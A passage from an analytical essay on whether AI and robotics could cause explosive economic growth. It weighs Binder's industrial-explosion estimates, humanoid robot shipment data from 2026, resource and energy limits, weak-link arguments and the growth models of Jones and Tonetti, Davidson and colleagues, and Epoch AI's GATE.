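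His figures also suggest that the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers is too high. Running every factory for all 168 hours of the week would increase the growth rate by only a little more than a factor of two. Existing equipment could therefore produce perhaps two or three times as much as it does now, and most of the remaining gain would come only after new equipment was built.

### The first few years

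These doubling times apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output and construction for nearly 20%, compared with about 1% and 5% in the US today. Robots make up only 1.4% of output.

Changing to this mix would take several years. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

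Some industries have grown this fast before, but usually from a small base. The table compares Binder's estimate with past expansions.

| What grew | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Yearly US production of military aircraft, 1940–1944 | 1 year |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 2 years |
| Industrial robots in use worldwide, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| China's economy, 1980–2010 | 7 years |
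| A fully automated economy (Binder's estimate) | 1 year |

American factories increased their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944 by taking over car plants, materials and workers from the rest of the economy. Output tripled in 1941 but rose by only about 12% in 1944. Solar panel production also depended on glass, metal and electricity from industries that were growing much more slowly.

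The aircraft record therefore suggests that robot production could grow very quickly at first. Car factories could switch to making robots, for example, since cars and robots use similar parts. But a whole economy can't grow by taking resources from elsewhere. No large economy has ever doubled in a year, so the case that one could do so year after year rests on calculation.

### Robots in 2026

Humanoid robot sales are growing fast, but the numbers are still tiny. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expects over 50,000 for the full year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Another 16,000 were shipped between July and September (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about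 80% of the world's total (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

The counts differ partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. The Chinese company Agibot leads the market with a range that includes robots on wheels, which its rival Unitree says should not count. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year and expects half a million in 2030, up from about 60,000 in 2026 (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). At that rate, the number would double about every 16 months, even without robots building robots.

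Few of these machines do the kind of work an industrial explosion would need. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

- entertainment and performances: 33.6%
- research and producing training data: 27%
- guiding visitors in public places: 19%
- manufacturing: 12.8%
- logistics: 4.9%.

By these figures, fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint said in December that such uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, although it expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. Much of the difference may come from its definition of "commercial", which could include a robot that greets customers in a shop.

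Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, with about 4 million in factories, but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Binder argues that the missing part is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. An AI that could see and plan as well as a person could do useful work even with simple grippers.

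Today's AI can't yet control robots reliably. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* attributes the gap between good demonstrations and unreliable work to a lack of varied training data. Robots have nothing comparable to the enormous amount of text that language models learned from. This shortage also helps explain why more than a quarter of new humanoids go to research and data production. Nvidia's ENPIRE software tries to automate that work by letting robots run repeated experiments on their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop.

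A robot's price may be less of a problem than its reliability. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, though Binder puts the present cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands. If a $30,000 robot could replace human labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it would produce about $263,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At half the speed for half the hours, it would take about 24 weeks. Shipment figures don't show which case is more realistic, because they don't measure how much work each robot does.

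Some parts are already hard to get. In April 2025, Elon Musk said Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Robot makers would also compete with data centres for memory chips. Binder thinks the machine tools that make robot parts would be scarce early in any large expansion.

### Ores, energy and land

An economy that doubled every year would soon use up its best mines, but Binder argues that even a large rise in the cost of mining would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1% of output. Over the first several doublings, he expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower growth from 79% to about 77% a year.

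Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or learned to mine poorer deposits. This is a good reason to doubt that materials would impose a permanent limit. But those adjustments often took decades, and an economy that doubled every year would have to make them much faster. Some materials could also be hard to replace. One commenter on Binder's series calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. People would use less as the price rose, but gold is important in electronics.

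Energy would slow growth more than metals would. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.5 if all the power came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, or to about 1.4 if it came from nuclear plants. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic for an economy that needs power all night. Factories that ran mainly in daylight would need less storage, but their machines would be idle more of the time.

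Land is a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, like a human body. To supply that much power, panels that turned 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet, an area nearly as large as all its land. Binder assumes a robot needs about 1,000 watts, so the same panels would run a tenth as many.

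Even so, panels on 1% of the land could run roughly 100 billion robots, or more than ten for every person, if the factories had another source of power. Reaching that number from 50,000 would take about 21 doublings. People would probably object to the mines, noise and pollution long before then. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but thinks stopping it would be hard, because companies could build in whichever state or country allowed them to. This argument is weaker if the expansion depends on a machine made in only one country, because that country's government could block its export.

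### Machine tools, chips and skill

An input-output table can hide such a machine because it records industries' purchases by dollar value, so a lithography machine and an ordinary lathe may both appear as machinery. In the discussion of Binder's series, some readers argued that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. But he acknowledged that he had not examined chip production in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

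The reply is convincing for an economy that has had time to prepare. Long construction times don't prevent fast growth if companies begin new factories before the last ones are finished. Binder calculates that the economy could double about every 1.5 years even if buildings were delayed by two years on average and equipment by six months. But an early expansion would have to start with today's suppliers, and a company like ASML can't make ten times as many machines just because customers offer more money.

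Skill is harder to measure than equipment. An experienced toolmaker may know from the sound of a cut that something is wrong without being able to explain how they know. Davidson and Hadshar accept that data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, which is one reason they expect industry to follow software. Their first stage, in which AI supervises human workers, might help because the AI would also record how the workers did their jobs. The recordings would still miss much of what workers feel through their hands unless the workers wore better sensors.

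Binder argues that robots wouldn't have to learn everything at once. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes the workers could learn the remaining task. If it took ten years of practice, the number of existing experts would limit production for much longer.

### Who would buy the output?

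People might not want twice as many goods every year. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that demand would last for a while, because giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is more than three doublings, and it doesn't include new kinds of goods.

After that, growth would depend on what the machines' owners wanted. Factories could buy each other's products for as long as someone wanted more factories, and governments might want them for military reasons. If two countries started at the same size and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production after two years. This gives rivals a strong reason to keep investing, but they could also agree to slow down or spend more on their citizens.

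Moderate saving would be enough for fast growth. Binder estimates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months. The US now invests less than a fifth of its output, so people would have to save much more. They might do so if investments paid for themselves within months, and they could still consume more each year as output grew.

### Why the loop could be stronger than in software

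In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that factories can grow without new ideas, whereas AI software on a fixed number of chips improves only when researchers discover something.

The difference shows in the mathematics. Let R be the number of robots. With unchanging technology, R grows exponentially:

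dR/dt = g × R

Now suppose robots and their supporting capital become half as expensive, and the growth rate therefore doubles, every time R has doubled n times. Then g is proportional to R^(1/n), and

dR/dt is proportional to R^(1 + 1/n)

The power is above 1 for any positive n, so growth is faster than exponential however slowly costs fall. A software loop accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, whereas industrial growth accelerates with any lasting improvement that outweighs the rising cost of ores, energy and land. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise gives the ability to expand an AI workforce as one of the main reasons to expect explosive growth. Once labour can grow along with capital, doubling both doubles output, and better technology raises it further.

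The proviso matters because costs would have to fall for everything in the loop. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if one kind of machine or building became cheaper much more slowly than the rest, it could hold back the whole expansion. The historical cost curves also come from industries that could buy whatever they needed from a much larger economy.

A strong feedback loop can still be slow. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI model almost immediately after training it, but even if someone designed a perfect humanoid robot tomorrow, the first few million would take years to make.

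## Would the slowest sectors hold back the whole economy?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists tend to give the low figures and AI researchers the high ones. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the difference largely to "weak links", tasks that limit the output of everything that depends on them. If AI made software, chips and robots abundant but people still had to do some essential work, that work could hold back the rest of the economy.

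### Why slow work takes a growing share of spending

A hospital needs both scans and nurses. If AI makes scans almost free, the hospital may order more of them, but it can't use them in place of nurses. Most of its budget will therefore go to nursing and other work that hasn't become cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

Suppose an economy spends half its money on an automated sector whose output grows 20% a year, and half on a sector that relies on people and whose output grows 1% a year. The two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The table shows what happens if this economy follows the constant-elasticity function used earlier for labour and research compute.

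| Year | Automated output | Human output | Total output | Share of spending on the human sector | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 85% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 38 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 97% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 237 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 99% | 1.1% |

Growth falls almost to the human sector's rate even though neither sector slows down. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend less than 1% of their money on them, so further improvements barely affect total output. If σ were 1, each sector would keep half of the spending, growth would stay at about 10%, and total output after 30 years would be 18 times its starting level instead of 2.7 times.

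*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence that computers have so far complemented other inputs. But this evidence predates the data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026, and it is a weaker guide to machines that could take over the work of the people who use them.

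The example also keeps the same tasks in each sector for 30 years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which machines take over human tasks one after another. Each time, workers move to the remaining tasks, so the economy produces more of what was scarce. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can be steady and workers can keep a constant share of income. This could explain how automation has continued for 150 years while American incomes kept growing at about 2% a year. The paper also found that growth could explode if AI automated all production of both goods and ideas.

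### What the history of automation implies

Jones and Tonetti measured how much past growth came from automation. They found that replacing a worker with a machine brings little benefit at first, because firms switch when the two cost about the same. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American business as a whole. If firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

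Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. Based on its answers, machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year in business as a whole and 4.2% in the computer industry. But if the true rate of automation was half as high, the 3.6-point difference almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary.

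Their choice of 0.3 for σ has better support. Most studies find that labour and capital are complements, with elasticities of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating another task, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

In their simplest calculation, machines become infinitely good at some of today's tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

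(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. If cognitive work makes up half of all labour, and so a third of the economy, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by a little under 20% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5, and to more than triple its current level with σ at 0.75.

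These calculations illustrate weak links well, but they are poor forecasts. They assume that displaced workers stay idle, when many could move to the remaining tasks. Software's 2% also measures only what software does now, and the main reason to expect large effects from AI is that it could do things software doesn't do yet.

Jones and Tonetti allow for both in a larger model, where new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and those tasks include research. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at today's growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must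 always do some essential tasks. Jones (2026) presented newer simulations in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and growth in the fast case there reaches 13% by 2040.

The slow simulation is closer to explosive growth than you would guess from its growth rates. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback, and growth eventually becomes explosive if that measure is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, so automating tasks only slightly faster than in the past would eventually make growth explosive. Even at 0.95, the economy would end up growing at 19% a year, though only after a very long time.

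If some tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow simulation, however, growth would look the same for 75 years whether or not such tasks existed.

### The condition for explosive growth

Other economists have found that explosive growth might require surprisingly little automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where AI works in research as well as in ordinary production. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote the paper with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.) With their estimates, growth becomes faster than exponential if

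fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Each f is the share of people's present tasks that AI has taken over in one part of the economy.

| Term | Part of the economy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| fS | Research on AI software | 1 |
| fH | Research on computing hardware | 5 |
| fA | Research on all other technology | 0.53 |
| fY | Production of goods and services | 1 |

To see where the weights come from, suppose the amount of AI labour doubles. If AI does 20% of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by 0.2 doublings. Assuming the returns to software research are 1, software also improves by 0.2 doublings, so the same chips can run 0.2 doublings more AI labour.

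In hardware research, the same 0.2 doublings of effort would improve chips by a full doubling, because the returns are five times as high. Returns are much lower in other research, where doubling the effort improves technology in general by only about a third of a doubling. That raises output by about 0.53 doublings once the economy has added machines and buildings to match. AI labour also produces goods and services directly, and the extra output from either source pays for more chips.

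The sum on the left is therefore the number of new doublings of AI labour that each original doubling produces. As in the software loop, progress keeps accelerating only if this number is above 1.

If AI took over the same share f of tasks everywhere, the sum would be 7.53f, and growth would become explosive once f reached about 13%. If AI took over tasks only in software and hardware research, the sum would be 6f and the threshold about 17%. Automating the rest of the economy therefore lowers the threshold only slightly.

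Hardware research has the largest weight because its historical returns are so high. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of final goods. By the weights in the condition, it has five times that effect, and ten times the effect of automating a task in research on other technology.

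Fully automating software research alone would make the sum exactly 1, the borderline case in which growth is exponential. A small change in the estimated returns would move the sum above or below 1. If a shortage of computing power for experiments reduced the software weight to 0.5, AI would also have to do 10% of hardware research for the sum to reach 1.

Growth rises steeply near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. At 8%, the sum is 0.6, so one doubling of AI labour leads to another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. At 12%, the sum is 0.9 and the total is about ten doublings.

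### How long an explosion might take

The condition gives no date. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth. The simplest hyperbolic equation shows why. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power n, the time to infinity is

1 / (n × starting growth rate)

With n at 0.5 and a starting rate of 20% a year, this is 10 years. Halving either the starting rate or n makes it 20 years, and halving both makes it 40. A forecast that starts from recent rates of AI progress therefore gives much earlier dates than one that starts from a slower rate, even if both predict explosive growth.

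In one of the paper's simulations, based on recent AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum is then 1.33, and hardware research contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 above the threshold, so the result depends heavily on a small amount of automation in one industry. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks and needs investment rates that the paper calls unrealistic. It shows how fast the feedback could be, but it is not a forecast for the early 2030s.

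The hardware weight is an extrapolation of Moore's law, but future returns could be lower as present chip technology nears its limits. The table shows the thresholds in that case.

| Returns to hardware research | Threshold if AI works in every sector | Threshold if AI works only in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% |

Even if hardware returns were 1, automating less than a third of tasks in every sector would be enough for an explosion. The general result therefore holds even if the hardware figure is far off, though the explosion would be slower.

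The history of automation makes the thresholds look less plausible. Machines take over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which adds up to 13% about every eight years, yet growth has never exploded. Davidson and colleagues could fairly reply that AI can help with both software and chips, while a combine harvester doesn't help design the next one. But computers have helped engineers design chips for decades without causing a growth explosion, so this difference may not be enough.

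### How quickly AI would have to take over more tasks

The 13% threshold assumes that σ is 1, so that AI keeps its share of spending however abundant it becomes. With complements (σ below 1), the share would shrink as AI became more abundant, as it did in the two-sector example. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector, which makes the sum about 1.5, and then takes over no further tasks. With σ at 0.5, AI's effective share would fall below 13% once AI labour had grown by only about 60% relative to human labour, so growth would stop being explosive almost as soon as it began.

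Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and think bottlenecks of this kind are important. They also show that AI can overcome it by taking over new tasks quickly enough. With the same function, AI keeps its share of spending if

(AI's share of tasks) / (people's share of tasks)

grows in proportion to AI labour, relative to human labour, raised to the power 1 − σ. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour doubles every year, this ratio has to rise by about 41% a year. AI that began with 20% of tasks would need about half of them after four years and 80% after eight.

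That would be far faster than any automation Jones and Tonetti measured. The tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 11% a year for the first four years and about 20% a year for the next four, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to reach half of all tasks in about three years. If each increase in AI labour took less than a year, the required pace would be higher still.

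A partial loss of AI's share wouldn't necessarily end the explosion, because the sum might start well above 1. If AI did all software and hardware research, for example, the sum would be 6 even without any automation elsewhere. But if people still had to do 5% of the research tasks, and those tasks were strong complements to the rest, they would limit research just as unautomated work limits the wider economy.

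### Investment and automation in one model

A threshold doesn't show whether anyone would pay for enough chips to reach it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a cycle in which companies invest in chips and research, which raises effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

In the model, compute has two uses. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the compute left for running the trained models determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task. Harder tasks need more compute for both uses. The tasks are always complements, so AI can't make up for a shortage of human work just by doing more of what it already does.

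Users of *GATE* can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited quantity, people do the other 10%, and σ is 0.5. If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, the economy's combined labour is worth 10 times as much as before. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 10 times as many workers, and combined labour is worth 100 times as much. *GATE* assumes free movement by default and calls the resulting estimate relatively aggressive. Retraining could matter a great deal when few tasks are left to automate, though learning a different occupation takes time.

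Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that the GATE model produces dramatic gains over roughly a decade, even though it treats tasks as complements. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of many studies, lists the model's addition to growth as 30 percentage points a year. The gains are this large because AI takes over tasks very quickly in the model, where automation is so valuable that it attracts enormous investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. Such a large investment could pay for itself because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by replacing them.

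Actual investment has been far lower. The four largest buyers of data-centre equipment plan to spend only about 3% of that sum in 2026. Epoch AI takes the gap as a sign that the world may be underinvesting in AI, but the model could equally be wrong about what investors know and what suppliers can deliver. In *GATE*, a single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit and, by default, knows in advance how much compute automation will take. Real investors don't know this, and they can't be sure of keeping the profits. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly, but chip suppliers sold out for years could not have absorbed anything near $25 trillion.

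With its default settings, Epoch AI's model predicted that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast discussion of the model. Growth in 2026 has been nowhere near on track for that figure. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the predictions are unrealistic. In particular, it says that AI in the model can replace people in every task without needing robots or other equipment, which removes one of the slowest parts of the process. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies outside AI, which would add to growth.

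Models also differ in how much growth they predict from full automation. The research organisation RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Replacement raised annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average, which is large by historical standards but far below 30. *GATE* is therefore most useful for showing how investment could speed up automation, and its numerical estimates deserve much less trust.

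### Where the two camps disagree

Both camps accept that weak links exist and that growth could explode once machines can do everything. They disagree about the period before then. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth becomes explosive when the last human tasks disappear. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth doesn't explode if AI stops taking over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give a simple rule for that period. As long as people must do some tasks, income per person can't grow for long much faster than

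(yearly rate at which people's remaining tasks shrink) / (1 − σ)

plus any improvement in how well people do those tasks, which has been small. The table leaves that improvement out.

| Rate at which remaining tasks shrink | Time to halve them | Growth with σ at 0.3 | Growth with σ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (US business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 4.2% a year (computer industry) | 17 years | 6% | 9% |
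| 7% a year | 10 years | 10% | 15% |
| 18% a year | 4 years | 30% | 43% |

Changing σ within this range matters much less than changing the pace of automation. Someone who expects 30% growth has to believe that machines will learn to do half of the remaining work about every four years, but doesn't have to believe that more software could make up for a lack of nurses or electricians.

Jones doubts this because past automation was slow even when the technology looked promising. He notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot-car race held by the US defence agency DARPA. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones adds that large gains will come only once machines can do the vast majority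 of the weak links.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues the opposite. AI systems now learn skills that carry over between tasks, unlike earlier machines, which did one job each, so the historical rate of automation may be a poor guide to the future. Bayesian Investor predicts general-purpose robots as productive as ordinary workers by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to that prediction. Jones and Tonetti think people may continue for decades to care for confused patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs growth depends on.

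The argument about general learning is a good reason to expect faster automation than in the past, and the growing length of the tasks AI can do on computers supports it. The date for robots is much less convincing because it depends on the claim that robot software is no longer the main obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with how unreliable robots still are.

Bayesian Investor is right, however, that some slow work matters more than others. In the two-sector example, total output grew only 2.7-fold while automated output grew 237-fold. If the automated sector made robots, chips and weapons, and the human sector provided schools and nursing, the economy's official growth rate would look ordinary during an industrial explosion. Slow growth in schools and nursing would limit how much better off people became, but it would not slow the factories. Slow human work could stop the number of robots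 from growing only if people remained essential to mining, construction, chipmaking or research.

Jones and Tonetti therefore differ from Davidson and colleagues mainly over how fast the set of tasks that still need people will shrink. If it keeps shrinking by 2% to 4% a year, slow sectors will hold back the whole economy for decades. If AI and robots make it shrink by 10% to 20% a year, growth could become explosive well before the middle of the century.
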